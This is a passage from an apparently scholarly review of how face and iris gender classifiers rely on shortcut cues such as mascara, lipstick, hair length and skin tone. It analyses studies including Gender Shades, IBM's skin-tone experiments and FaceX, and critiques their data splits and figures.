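Part of the high accuracy came from overlap between the training and test sets, not from make-up. Tapia and colleagues had meant their earlier dataset to contain 1,500 people, but because of a selection error it had fewer than 500, with about six images each. A random split therefore put pictures of the same person into both sets. They replaced the dataset with Gender-from-Iris (GFI), which has 3,000 images, one of each eye of 750 men and 750 women. With one image per eye, they could make the test person-disjoint,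 meaning nobody in the test set is also in the training set. The accuracy of a classifier that used the whole iris code fell from 87% to 77% for left eyes and from 85% to 75% for right eyes.

In *Gender-from-Iris or Gender-from-Mascara?*, Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer (2017) repeated the comparison with a small neural network and averaged the results over ten random splits. The network was 77% accurate on the old dataset and 61% on GFI. An iris identifies its owner, so a network that has trained on one picture of a woman's eye can recognise the next picture and repeat the label. Suppose that it recognises a share $q$ of the test images and is right on 61% of the rest. Then

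$$q+0.61\,(1-q)=0.77,$$

which gives $q\approx 0.41$. Recognising two test images in five would be enough to explain the whole difference.

The two datasets also differ in the number of people and images, so the 16 points don't measure the effect of the overlap alone. Lagree and Bowyer had made a cleaner comparison for ethnicity in *Predicting Ethnicity and Gender from Iris Texture*, changing only how they split the same 1,200 images. Accuracy was 90.6% with a person-disjoint split and 96.2% without one. They also tested whether their classifiers could distinguish two arbitrary groups of people, balanced for gender and ethnicity. Accuracy was between 48.4% and 50.5%, so their person-disjoint test did not find differences where there were none. For gender, accuracy was only about 62%.

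Published accounts differ on whether the study by Thomas and colleagues followed this rule. The 2017 paper lists it as not person-disjoint, while Lagree and Bowyer, who worked at the same university as Thomas, write that it was.

### Training with and without made-up eyes

Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer then checked which GFI images showed mascara or eyeliner. They found it in just over 60% of the women's images and none of the men's. A rule that labelled every eye with makeup female and every other eye male would be right on all the men and about 60% of the women, or about 80% of the dataset. Their networks were also about 80% accurate on whole-eye images, so that accuracy alone is no evidence that the networks had learned anything except makeup.

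The simplest test used only the average brightness of each image. Images of women with make-up were darker than those of men, and a single brightness threshold separated the two groups with about 63% accuracy. The same kind of threshold did no better than chance at separating men from women without make-up. Even the segmented iris was darker in women with make-up, although mascara should not appear there. A network trained on the raw pixels of the unwrapped iris was about 60% accurate, so it may have learned little more than average brightness.

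The researchers then trained networks on different parts of the dataset. A network trained on everyone was most accurate on women with make-up and least accurate on women without it. Leaving women with make-up out of training raised accuracy on the other women, lowered it on men, and slightly lowered overall accuracy. Leaving out women without make-up instead raised overall accuracy to 64% for iris images and 88% for images of the whole eye.

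Much of the rise to 88% may reflect an easier test. In a follow-up, *Predicting Gender From Iris Texture May Be Harder Than It Seems*, Kuehlkamp and Bowyer (2018) again used the GFI images and left women without make-up out of training, but they tested on all the groups. With one type of classifier, whole-eye accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 80.5% after training on everyone. If every woman in a dataset wears mascara, a network can score very well on it without being any better at classifying women in general.

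In another of the 2017 experiments, the researchers trained a network on the occlusion masks alone, which record only which parts of the iris the software marked as covered. The network predicted gender correctly about 60% of the time. Networks trained on the iris itself scored between 57% and 66%, depending on how the researchers processed the texture. The outline of the lids and lashes was therefore nearly as informative as the iris.

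An older result seems to be evidence against this. When Tapia and colleagues segmented a second set of images by hand, accuracy rose from 77% to 85% for left eyes and from 78% to 85% for right eyes. If stray lashes had been the main cue, cleaner segmentation should have lowered accuracy. They also found that lashes lying across the iris often led to errors. The classifier mislabelled 67 of 117 such left-eye images, and they counted mascara as an obstacle to recognising women. So lashes can mislead a classifier as well as help it. But every image still had its own mask, and given the mask experiment, careful segmentation might only have given the classifier a better outline of the lashes.

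### Where the cues lie

For the 2018 study, Kuehlkamp and Bowyer assembled a larger dataset called GFI-C (the C stands for cosmetics). It contains 6,240 images of 2,005 people, chosen by hand for focus and a clear view of the iris. Of the 1,023 women, 562 appear only with make-up, 318 only without, and 143 both ways. None of the men wears make-up. The researchers split the data at random 30 times, with no person in both the training and test sets. They fine-tuned VGG-16, the same architecture that John and colleagues used, on different training groups, and always tested it on images from all the groups.

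| Trained on | Whole eye | Unwrapped iris |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80.8% | 63.4% |
| Men and women without make-up | 69.0% | 56.3% |
| Men and women with make-up | 77.5% | 61.6% |

Accuracy was 17 points higher on images of the whole eye than on images of the iris alone. Leaving out the women with make-up lowered accuracy by 12 points on the whole eye and 7 on the iris, while leaving out the women without make-up lowered it by about 3 and 2. The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of make-up, because the dataset has 705 women with make-up to train on and only 461 without. Still, the drop on the iris images is hard to explain unless traces of make-up survived the segmentation.

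The 69% also shows that the eye region holds cues other than makeup, since this network never trained on a made-up eye. The brow is probably one of them. Kuehlkamp and Bowyer cite a study of infrared face images in which classifiers were 86 to 97% accurate on the eye region, 80 to 84% with the eyebrow removed and 80 to 95% on the eyebrow alone. Many of the cues must also be coarse. *Periocular Soft Biometrics* (Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and Bigun, 2026) describes an experiment by Bobeldyk and Ross in which accuracy was still 77.6% on eye images shrunk to 5 by 6 pixels. An image that small can't show iris texture, though it might still show a dark band of lashes or a heavy brow.

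To locate the cues more precisely, Kuehlkamp and Bowyer covered parts of the iris images and retrained. They first calculated, for each point $p$ of the unwrapped iris, the share $c(p)$ of images in which that point was free of lids and lashes. They then kept only the points above some threshold $\tau$:

$$M_\tau(p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c(p)>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

All images get the same mask, so its shape cannot be used to predict gender. Average accuracy was 64.2% without masking, 56.8% with the threshold at 70%, and 53.4% when only points with a better than 99% chance of being clear remained. The smaller area might have lowered accuracy by itself, so the researchers compared the iris at the 70% threshold with a region of the same size outside it, and the outside region gave higher accuracy.

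Each network here was both trained and tested on masked images, so the test images resembled its training data, unlike with an occlusion map. But the result shows how much information a region holds for a newly trained network, and the original network may have used that region less or more. The remaining 3.4 points above chance could be a real trace of gender in the iris, or a few lashes that still cross the clearest part of the ring.

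Bobeldyk and Ross report far better results for the iris. On another dataset, with no person in both the training and test sets, they predicted gender with about 79% accuracy from the iris, 82% from the eye with the iris removed and 86% from the whole image. Kuehlkamp and Bowyer object that the "iris-only" pictures also contained some lid, lashes and white of the eye. Bobeldyk and Ross examined the influence of blur, eye colour and race, but not make-up, so their figures don't show how much of the 79% comes from the iris itself.

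### What make-up labels add to a map

A map of the eye could not have produced these findings. Viedma, Tapia and colleagues (2019), in *Relevant features for Gender Classification in NIR Periocular Images*, ranked features of eye images by how well they separated men from women, and marked the best ones on a photograph. The marks covered most of the area around the eye but avoided the iris. When the team blacked out the iris, the best accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 80.0% for left eyes and from 85.7% to 84.3% for right eyes. Both results agree with Kuehlkamp and Bowyer's that the useful features lie mostly outside the iris. But the images had no make-up labels, so the marks, like the bright eye corners in the CelebA study, don't show whether those features come from mascara or from the lashes themselves.

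When images are labelled for make-up, researchers can compare a network's accuracy on women with and without it, even though both groups have lashes in the same place. They can also change how often make-up occurs with the label "female" in the training data and measure the effect. In the iris studies, this changed accuracy.

Labelling images for mascara may not isolate its effect. Women who wore mascara to the photo session may also differ from those who didn't in other ways, such as age or how they shape their brows, and leaving the mascara wearers out of training removes those differences too. Kuehlkamp and Bowyer found a sign that the two sets of images differed in other ways. Of 18 simple measurements, the height of the iris in the picture best separated eyes with and without make-up. Mascara could affect this measurement only by misleading the software that locates the iris.

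The 143 women photographed both with and without mascara offer a way around this problem, because researchers could compare a classifier's confidence on two pictures of the same eye. Kuehlkamp and Bowyer used the pairs only as a small training group and did not report this comparison. It would have been a larger and better controlled version of the make-up test that John and colleagues ran on web photographs. Even then, annotators can label only the make-up they notice, and they can label only cues that somebody has already thought of.

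### Eye images after 2018

Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer recommended that researchers keep training and test sets person-disjoint, average results over many random splits and annotate make-up. They also called for new datasets without mascara. These would show how much gender information the bare eye contains, but not how a classifier behaves on the many people who wear make-up. A labelled dataset such as GFI-C is more useful for that.

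Few researchers seem to have taken up the advice on make-up. An August 2026 survey by Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues lists the best published results on 25 public datasets, including gender accuracies of 99.7% on two collections of eye images. They discuss cosmetics as a confounder only when describing Kuehlkamp and Bowyer's study. They also warn that some papers still have the same people in the training and test sets, and ask for standard benchmarks in which no person appears in both. Gender accuracy tends to be higher in ordinary colour photographs than in infrared images, which they attribute to skin texture and pigmentation. Eyeshadow and other coloured make-up could also contribute, but nobody can check this without make-up labels.

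Hasan and Mstafa (2025) say in the abstract of *Exploring the Feasibility of Deep Learning Techniques for Accurate Gender Classification* that cosmetics can affect accuracy, and they present the eye region as a way to address this. They report 99% accuracy on one dataset of colour eye images and 96% on another. But they do not label make-up or compare eyes with and without it, and mascara and eyeliner are at least as prominent in a picture of the eye as in one of the whole face.

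Their first dataset has six images of each of 720 students, three per eye. They describe a split by number of images, with 70% for training, and do not mention keeping each student on one side. If the split was random, the chance that at least one of a test image's five companions was in the training set is

$$1-0.3^5\approx 0.998,$$

so nearly every test image would show a student whom the network had already trained on. For another picture of the very same eye, the chance is $1-0.3^2=0.91$. The second dataset consists of eyes cropped from face pictures on Ruskino, a Russian film website. Many of the women in it are therefore probably actresses, photographed in make-up much like the women in CelebA.

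## Why gender classifiers failed more often on darker-skinned women

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) used annotators' skin-type labels to audit the gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. All three classifiers failed most often on women with darker skin.

Buolamwini and Gebru needed photographs balanced by both gender and skin type for the audit, but existing test sets were unbalanced. In Adience, for example, 86% of the people had lighter skin. They therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden to create the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. A dermatologist placed each person on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which describes how skin reacts to the sun. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The gender labels were based on names,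 titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. The table shows the share of each group that the services mislabelled in 2017.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The services were between 88% and 94% accurate overall, but darker-skinned women, who made up 21% of the people tested, accounted for at least 61% of each service's errors.

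The paper defines its error rate as the share of a service's "female" or "male" outputs that are wrong, but its counts don't fit that definition. If IBM mislabelled 34.7% of the 271 darker-skinned women and 12.0% of the 318 darker-skinned men, it labelled 177 women and 38 men as female. Women then make up $177/215=82.3\%$ of the "female" outputs, but the paper reports 82.3% as the share of women labelled correctly, so it seems to have swapped the two measures.

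Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether poor photographs could have caused the gap, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. They checked the South African portraits, which were consistent and showed people of many skin types. In that group, the services mislabelled between 24% and 36% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned women, although there were only about 27 lighter-skinned women.

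The difference in accuracy does not show which visual feature caused the errors. About 263 of the 271 darker-skinned women were members of African parliaments, and about 269 of the 296 lighter-skinned women were members of Nordic ones. Any difference between the two groups in hairstyle, make-up, jewellery or face shape could have produced the same error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru cautioned that skin tone alone might not be responsible, and that it might be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. The companies did not disclose their training data.

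### Changing the skin and nothing else

*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) looked for the cause by changing the skin tone in photographs and measuring how the classifier's score changed. The study tested Watson, IBM's own service. In August 2018, Watson correctly labelled 82.5% of darker-skinned women and 98.5% of lighter-skinned women on the study's own version of the benchmark, which had 1,204 portraits. All ten authors listed IBM Research as an affiliation, so they had an interest in what explained this gap, though they did not dispute that it existed.

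They first separated each pixel's brightness from its colour. In these portraits, dark and light skin had nearly the same colour values and differed almost entirely in brightness. This let them change a person's apparent skin tone by adjusting brightness alone, which they did in two ways.

The first method, luminance mode-shift, finds the most common brightness among the skin pixels and moves it to a new value. If that brightness is 90 and the target is 130, the software adds 40. This takes milliseconds, but some of the results look unnatural. The second method, optimal transport, changes the whole distribution of brightness to match that of another person's skin:

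$$I^*=\arg\min_{I'}\lVert I-I'\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu(I')=\mu_{\text{target}}$$

Here $I$ is the brightness of the original image and $\mu$ is the distribution of brightness over the skin. The method chooses the picture closest to the original among those with the target distribution. It gives the darkest pixel the darkest target value, the next darkest pixel the next value, and so on, so shadows and highlights stay in place. The results look more realistic, but each takes up to a minute to compute, so the researchers used only ten target skin tones.

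Watson's score runs from 0 for "female" to 1 for "male". Lightening the faces of the 212 darker-skinned women changed the average score of 86.6% of them by no more than 0.1 with the first method, and of 76.6% with the second. It corrected the label for 5 women with the first method and 9 with the second. Darkening the faces of the 296 lighter-skinned women produced no new errors with the first method and two with the second.

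The team also calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average change in score in each of these four tests. Three of the intervals included zero. The fourth, for using optimal transport to lighten the skin of darker-skinned women, ran from −0.071 to −0.003, a small shift towards "female".

Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. That describes the average woman in the set fairly well, but it is less accurate for the women Watson misclassified. Watson's accuracy of 82.5% means about 37 errors among 212 women, so the 9 labels corrected by lightening the skin are about a quarter of the errors. The net effect may be smaller, because the team did not report whether lightening made any correct labels wrong.

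*Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, 2019) repeated the test on DEX, the celebrity-trained classifier that John and colleagues also mapped. The face detectors missed 35 of the 212 darker-skinned women, twice the rate for lighter-skinned women. DEX misclassified 39 of the remaining 177. Lightening corrected 8 of these errors with the first method and 10 with the second, and this time both confidence intervals excluded zero. The abstract is more cautious, describing the findings as "initial evidence" that skin type alone does not drive the disparity.

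The first method may also understate the effect. As printed, its formula adds the same amount of brightness to the whole picture, including the eyes and lips. If the skin has a brightness of 100 and the eye region 60, adding 20 to both lowers the contrast between them from 0.25 to 0.20, by the measure used earlier for facial contrast. Naturally lighter skin would raise the contrast. The edit would therefore push a classifier that associates strong contrast with women towards "male", although it was meant to test for a push towards "female".

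### Hair length

Muthukumar and colleagues noticed that most of the darker-skinned women whom Watson labelled male had short hair. They then compared Watson's accuracy across hair lengths for all the women in the set.

| Hair | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 75% | 90% |
| Long | 92% | 99.5% |

Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women, at 72% compared with 46%. These figures allow a rough estimate of how much hair length contributes to the gap. They imply an accuracy of about 80% for darker-skinned women and 95% for lighter-skinned women. If the darker-skinned women had worn their hair short as rarely as the others, their accuracy would have been

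$$0.46\times 75\%+0.54\times 92\%\approx 84\%$$

so hair length would account for about 4 of the 15 points. The estimate is rough partly because the published figures disagree. The table implies about 43 errors among darker-skinned women, the accuracy of 82.5% implies 37, and the text counts 33.

Changing hairstyles in photographs was too difficult in 2018, so the team removed the hair by cropping the portraits to the face and trained new classifiers on 20,000 CelebA images. One classifier, which used Watson's face features, was right on 66.3% of darker-skinned women and 80.6% of lighter-skinned women. Another, built on a different network, was right on 82.5% of darker-skinned women and 97.6% of lighter-skinned women with one setting, and on 75.4% and 95.5% with a second. All of them were right on more than 91% of the men in either group. A gap of 14 to 20 points between the two groups of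 women can therefore occur even when the hair is cropped out.

The team took this as evidence that hair did not cause the higher error rate. But these classifiers had learned from pictures cropped to exclude hair, so they had to use whatever remained, like the networks that Kuehlkamp and Bowyer trained on masked irises. Watson processed pictures that included hair and may well have relied on it.

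### The smallest picture that keeps its label

The researchers then looked for the features that a gender classifier does use. They chose contrastive explanations, a method that searches for the smallest part of an image that still yields the same label. The search starts from a nearly empty picture, whereas an occlusion map starts from the whole face.

Let $X$ be the photograph, $k$ the label that the network gives it and $\Delta$ the reduced picture. The method solves

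$$\min_{\Delta}\; c\,\max\Big\{\max_{k'\neq k} f(\Delta)_{k'}-f(\Delta)_k,\ -\kappa\Big\}+\beta\lVert\Delta\rVert_1+\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2$$

where $f(\Delta)_k$ is the network's raw score for label $k$ on the reduced picture. The first term is large if another label wins and falls as $k$ takes the lead, until the lead reaches $\kappa$, which the team set to 10. Suppose that a picture of the lips alone scores 9 for "female" and 4 for "male". The lead is 5, so adding the eyes can still lower the first term. Once the lead is 10, adding more gains nothing. The other two terms charge for every pixel that is not zero, and the second of them charges most for large values, so the search removes whatever the label can do without. The constants $c$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms.

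The lips, eyes and cheeks remained for women, and the nose and forehead for men. Because the result is a picture rather than a set of scores, it keeps some information that a saliency map loses, such as the pink or red of the women's lips. Muthukumar and colleagues attributed this colouring to the make-up worn by celebrities in the training data, and called lip and eye make-up strong predictors of a "female" label.

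However, these explanations describe a small substitute network, not Watson. The method needs access to a network's internals, and the team, although at IBM, had only Watson's scores, so it trained the substitute on 162,768 CelebA images. The substitute mislabelled 13.2% of the lighter-skinned women, compared with Watson's 1.5%, so the two clearly worked differently. A network trained on CelebA is also the kind most likely to have learned a make-up shortcut, whether or not Watson had. The researchers could have made an occlusion map of Watson itself, since that requires only scores.

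The saliency maps also do not explain why the network failed more often on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned women. The published average covers all women in the set, and the team did not compare the women the network classified correctly with those it got wrong. The team argued that cheekbones and lips differ on average between women of African and European descent, so a network trained mostly on women of European descent should do worse on women of African descent. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. John and colleagues later suggested that eye make-up explains the failures of commercial classifiers, but this is also untested.

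Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020), in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, also suspected face shape. They trained several networks on a collection balanced by race and tested them on cropped faces. Most were about 91% accurate overall, but all of them did worst on Black women, averaging 74.9%. A shortage of training pictures probably doesn't explain this. The training set had 6,137 pictures of Black women and only 2,847 of Middle Eastern women, yet the networks were more accurate on Middle Eastern women than on any other women except Latinas. But the groups were made up of different people, so make-up and any hair left in the crop could have contributed.

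### Editing one attribute at a time

Image generators later let researchers change hair as well as skin. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) used one to make sets of artificial faces that differ only in chosen attributes. The researchers all worked at Amazon Web Services, which sells face analysis, but they tested two networks of their own, one trained on CelebA and one on the race-balanced FairFace collection. On a replica of the parliament portraits, both networks did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial services had.

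The generator turns a list of numbers $\mathbf{z}$ into a picture of a face. Annotators first rated 5,000 random faces for gender, skin tone, hair length and other attributes. From these ratings the team calculated, for each attribute $j$, the direction $\mathbf{n}_j$ in which a change to $\mathbf{z}$ changes that attribute fastest. Moving straight along the direction for hair length also made faces with shorter hair look more masculine, because the two directions overlap. The team therefore moved along an adjusted direction $\mathbf{v}_j$:

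$$\mathbf{z}'=\mathbf{z}+\alpha\,\mathbf{v}_j,\qquad \mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{n}_k=0\ \text{ for every other attribute } k$$

The second condition means that a step of any size $\alpha$ leaves the predicted values of the other attributes unchanged. The team made 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Annotators then rated all 8,000 faces again, and the team used these ratings as the labels instead of the generator's settings. After removing unrealistic, ambiguous and young faces, the team kept 5,335 faces.

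Both networks made more errors on women with short hair than those with long hair. Facial hair, make-up and age also affected the error rate, but skin tone had a negligible effect. Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that hair length largely explained the gap in the parliament portraits, since few of the lighter-skinned women there had short hair.

This agrees with the IBM experiments on skin tone. The results on hair are also compatible, though they seem contradictory, because short hair can cause errors in a classifier that sees the whole head, while a classifier restricted to the face fails for some other reason. If both are true, adding women with short hair to the training data would close only part of the gap.

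A third experiment did find an effect of skin tone. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) used a generator to lighten and darken the skin in 30,000 CelebA photographs, then ran the results through three commercial services and a public classifier trained on FairFace. The table shows the share of each group labelled correctly. "Unedited" means the generator redrew the face without changing the skin, so its drawing errors affect all the columns.

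| Classifier | Men, unedited | Men, lighter | Men, darker | Women, unedited | Women, lighter | Women, darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 94.8% | 90.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Microsoft | 95.8% | 92.6% | 97.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Clarifai | 85.9% | 80.1% | 92.2% | 95.3% | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| FairFace | 92.9% | 87.6% | 96.6% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.2% |

All four classifiers moved towards "female" when the skin became lighter and towards "male" when it became darker. The one clear interval in the 2018 study and Russell's work on facial contrast are both consistent with this pattern.

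Balakrishnan and colleagues could easily have missed such an effect. They modelled errors for men and women together, so the errors that a shift towards "female" adds for men would be partly offset by those it removes for women. They found no consistent pattern when they compared the groups separately, but each group had only about 670 faces on average, too few to reliably detect a change of one or two percentage points.

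The effect is also too small to explain the 2018 audit's results. Darker skin raised Microsoft's error rate for women about fourfold in this test, from 0.22% to 0.89%. Buolamwini and Gebru found error rates of 1.7% for lighter-skinned women and 20.8% for darker-skinned women. A fourfold rise from 1.7% would give only about 7%. This estimate is rough because the service had changed since 2017 and the edit may not match the difference in skin tone between the two groups.

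These results depend on the image editor changing only what the researchers intended. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that theirs often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which may be why long hair did not seem to raise the error rate for men. It also tended to add earrings when it made a darker-skinned man look female. Earrings would help a classifier recognise darker-skinned women, and nobody had labelled them. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes a similar problem with a more recent editor, which tended to remove make-up when used to alter feminine features. An experiment that used it to vary perceived sex would therefore vary make-up as well. Having people label the edited pictures catches some of these side effects, but Thong and colleagues kept the original gender labels. If their lighter-skinned men also had softer features,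 the effect of those features would be attributed to skin tone.

### Error gaps in 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements still find large gaps between women and men, but they use generated faces. *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used classifiers, InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace, on 13,200 faces made with the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. The prompts asked for a front photo of an Asian, Black or White man or woman, usually with an adjective such as "happy" or "unintelligent". *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) adds another 13,200 faces made with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The table gives the accuracy on those newer faces when the prompt had no adjective.

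| Classifier | Men | Women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsightFace | 89.8% | 83.0% | 58.5% |
| DeepFace | 100% | 76.5% | 58.5% |
| FairFace | 100% | 99.8% | over 99% |

The figures for the older generator are worse for Black women, at 39.5% for InsightFace and 32.5% for DeepFace. The InsightFace figures for this generator are also inconsistent, since the main text gives an average of 80.9% on women but the three figures by race in the appendix average 62.2%.

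An answer counted as correct if it matched the word "man" or "woman" in the prompt. Nobody checked what the face looked like, so the generator may have caused some of the errors. In the earlier experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, annotators sometimes labelled a face male when the generator was meant to produce a female one. However, the FairFace row shows that one classifier matched the prompt for nearly all the Black women, so most of those faces must contain usable cues that the other two classifiers failed to use.

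Adjectives in the prompt changed the results. With "unhappy" in the prompt, accuracy on images of women from the newer generator fell to 12.3% for InsightFace and 9.7% for DeepFace. For images of unhappy Black women, InsightFace was right 1% of the time. Doh and colleagues observed that the women in these images looked sad, older and less groomed, and wore no make-up.

Doh and colleagues (2025) suggest that the missing make-up could be one reason for the errors. They say the 2018 IBM study found that state-of-the-art classifiers rely heavily on cosmetics around the eyes and lips, but that finding came from the small substitute network trained on CelebA. The faces Doh and colleagues used can't show whether make-up is responsible, because age, expression and make-up all change with the same adjective. They call for a study that separates the three, which would mean adding make-up to the unhappy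 faces without changing the frown or the wrinkles.

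## Lipstick, glasses and hair as measured shortcuts in CelebA

Researchers suspected that gender classifiers use glasses as a cue several years before anyone measured the effect. Arriaga, Plöger and Valdenegro (2017), in *Real-time Convolutional Neural Networks for Emotion and Gender Classification*, trained small networks for a household robot, including a gender classifier that was about 95% accurate on celebrity photographs from IMDb. They reported that glasses can interfere with its output, possibly because most people with glasses in the training photographs were labelled "man", but gave no counts or error rates to support this. Their published saliency maps came from the robot's emotion classifier, which sometimes labelled people with glasses "angry" because it treated dark frames as a frown.

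Saliency maps of the same classifier vary from face to face, so a handful of them could not show how the classifier behaves overall. Two later projects reduced thousands of maps to a few numbers for each classifier. One averages the saliency scores within each part of the face, and the other measures how closely the maps for two labels overlap.

### Average scores for 19 face regions

In *FaceX*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) divided face photographs into 19 regions, such as the upper lip, the left eyebrow, hair, earrings and background. They tested their classifiers on CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 CelebA images with each region outlined, and kept those images out of training. A separate network can outline the regions in other photographs.

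For each image $i$, the method makes a Grad-CAM map $G_i$ with values between 0 and 1. It averages the map within each region $r$ and then averages the results over images:

$$\text{IoR}_{i,r}=\frac{\sum_{h,w}G_i(h,w)\,M_{i,r}(h,w)}{\sum_{h,w}M_{i,r}(h,w)},\qquad \text{IoR}_r=\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_i \text{IoR}_{i,r}$$

Here $M_{i,r}$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, $h$ and $w$ index the pixels, and $N_r$ is the number of images that contain the region. IoR stands for intersection over region.

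Suppose the lips cover 2,000 pixels whose scores add up to 1,200, and the hair covers 60,000 pixels whose scores add up to 6,000. The average score per pixel is then 0.60 for the lips and 0.10 for the hair, although the hair's total is five times as large. A classifier that relied on the ends of long hair and ignored the rest of the hair would therefore have a low average score for hair.

Dividing by $N_r$ also keeps photographs without the region from lowering the average. If necklaces score 0.50 where they appear but only one photograph in six shows one, counting the others as zero would lower the average to about 0.08. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, offer both ways of counting for a similar method that works on any kind of photograph. They trace the idea to a 2019 method that averaged saliency over one region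 at a time, such as the ink marks that doctors draw next to skin lesions. They point out that such a score means little unless it is compared with the score of another region or network.

FaceX also displays the highest-scoring small patches from each region, which restores some of the information about appearance that a map loses. A row of painted lips suggests that the classifier uses lipstick, but it does not show how the classifier would respond to the same lips unpainted.

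### Planted shortcuts

Sarridis and colleagues tested whether the averages reveal a known shortcut by planting shortcuts in the training data. They selected CelebA images so that one attribute matched the label 99% of the time. In the lipstick version, 99% of the women wore lipstick and 99% of the men did not. They trained a gender classifier on each such set, did the same for age, and ranked the 19 regions by average score. The last column of the table shows the ranks, where the paper gives them, for a gender classifier trained on CelebA without a planted shortcut.

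| Planted cue | Region | Rank, gender | Rank, age | Rank, gender, nothing planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | Lips | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smiling | Mouth | 1 | 1 | not given |
| Necklace | Necklace | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Blond hair | Hair | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Earrings | Earrings | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Glasses | Glasses | 6 | 3 | not given |

The regions with planted cues had an average rank of 2.25, compared with an expected rank of 10 in a random order. This average alone doesn't show that the method works, because the lips rank first even without a planted cue, and necklaces and earrings each rose by only one place. Hair rose from eighteenth to third, so it provides the best evidence that the method can detect a change in what a gender classifier has learned.

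Sarridis and colleagues treat the sixth-place ranking of glasses as a failure of their method, and suggest that the small number of training images with glasses (3,114) may have contributed. The top regions were the eyes, eyebrows and nose, which are next to the glasses or behind them. The classifier may still have learned the shortcut. On a face without glasses, the evidence of their absence is at the eyes and the bridge of the nose, and FaceX attributes it to those regions.

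When the team selected training images to make earrings a cue for gender, the lips ranked high in the saliency maps. Women in CelebA who wear earrings also tend to wear lipstick, so selecting for earrings also selects for lipstick, and the team suspects that lipstick was easier to learn. Label errors may also have weakened the earrings cue. Wu and colleagues checked 500 cropped CelebA images labelled as showing earrings and found the label wrong in 17% of them, in some cases probably because the crop had removed the earrings. At that rate, if 99% of the women in a set have the earrings label, only about 82% would visibly wear earrings. The error rate for necklace labels was 56%.

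The ranking test assumes that a classifier trained with a planted cue relies on that cue. Sarridis and colleagues made this assumption because no independent record exists of what a network has learned, but they warn that nothing guarantees it. A low rank can mean that the map missed the cue or that the classifier never used it, and a high rank can have some other cause, as with the lips. Accuracy on discordant examples would have helped to distinguish these cases. A classifier that relied on earrings alone would be wrong on half of a test set in which earrings were equally common among men and women. The team used balanced test sets of this kind but reported only the ranks.

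An artificial mark avoids part of the problem because, unlike earrings, it doesn't naturally occur alongside other features. Hinns and Martens put watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs and trained networks to tell zebras from horses. The watermark's average score was 0.0135, and the next highest was the mane's, at 0.0051.

In 12 more trials, Sarridis and colleagues planted two cues at once, such as lipstick and necklaces. The higher-ranked of the two regions had an average rank of 1.25 and the other 6.67, and both reached the top three in only four trials. The team attributes this to a network gaining little from learning a second cue once it has learned the easier one. A rule based on one cue is already right on 99% of the training images, so a second cue can add at most one percentage point. A map that reveals one shortcut therefore doesn't rule out another that a network would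 use if the first disappeared.

### Celebrity and everyday photographs

The classifier in the last column of the table above has a counterpart trained on FairFace, the race-balanced collection mentioned earlier. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) took most of its 108,501 faces from Flickr. They wanted to avoid celebrity pictures because the people in them may be more attractive than average and the photographers are usually professionals. They labelled 7,125 random faces to estimate the racial mix of each country's photographs, then used the estimates to decide how many images to take from each country. They stopped taking images from the United States and Europe once they had enough white faces. Each label for race, gender and age needed the agreement of at least two of three online workers, and the dataset was not labelled or balanced for make-up.

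Sarridis and colleagues tested both classifiers on the same CelebA photographs and compared the ranks of five regions. They chose regions linked to the attributes that most often accompany the gender label.

| Region | Trained on CelebA | Trained on FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| Lips | 1 | 13 |
| Necklace | 3 | 6 |
| Earrings | 6 | 4 |
| Skin | 7 | 7 |
| Hair | 18 | 16 |

They conclude that the FairFace classifier does not reproduce CelebA's biases. The lips fit this conclusion, since they fell by 12 places, but the other regions moved by three places or fewer, and two of them moved up. They acknowledge that the FairFace classifier also gave high scores to earrings, necklaces and glasses. Lips may matter less to it because people on Flickr wear less lipstick than actresses do. However, the two collections also differ in age, race, lighting and picture quality, and the comparison uses only one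 network for each.

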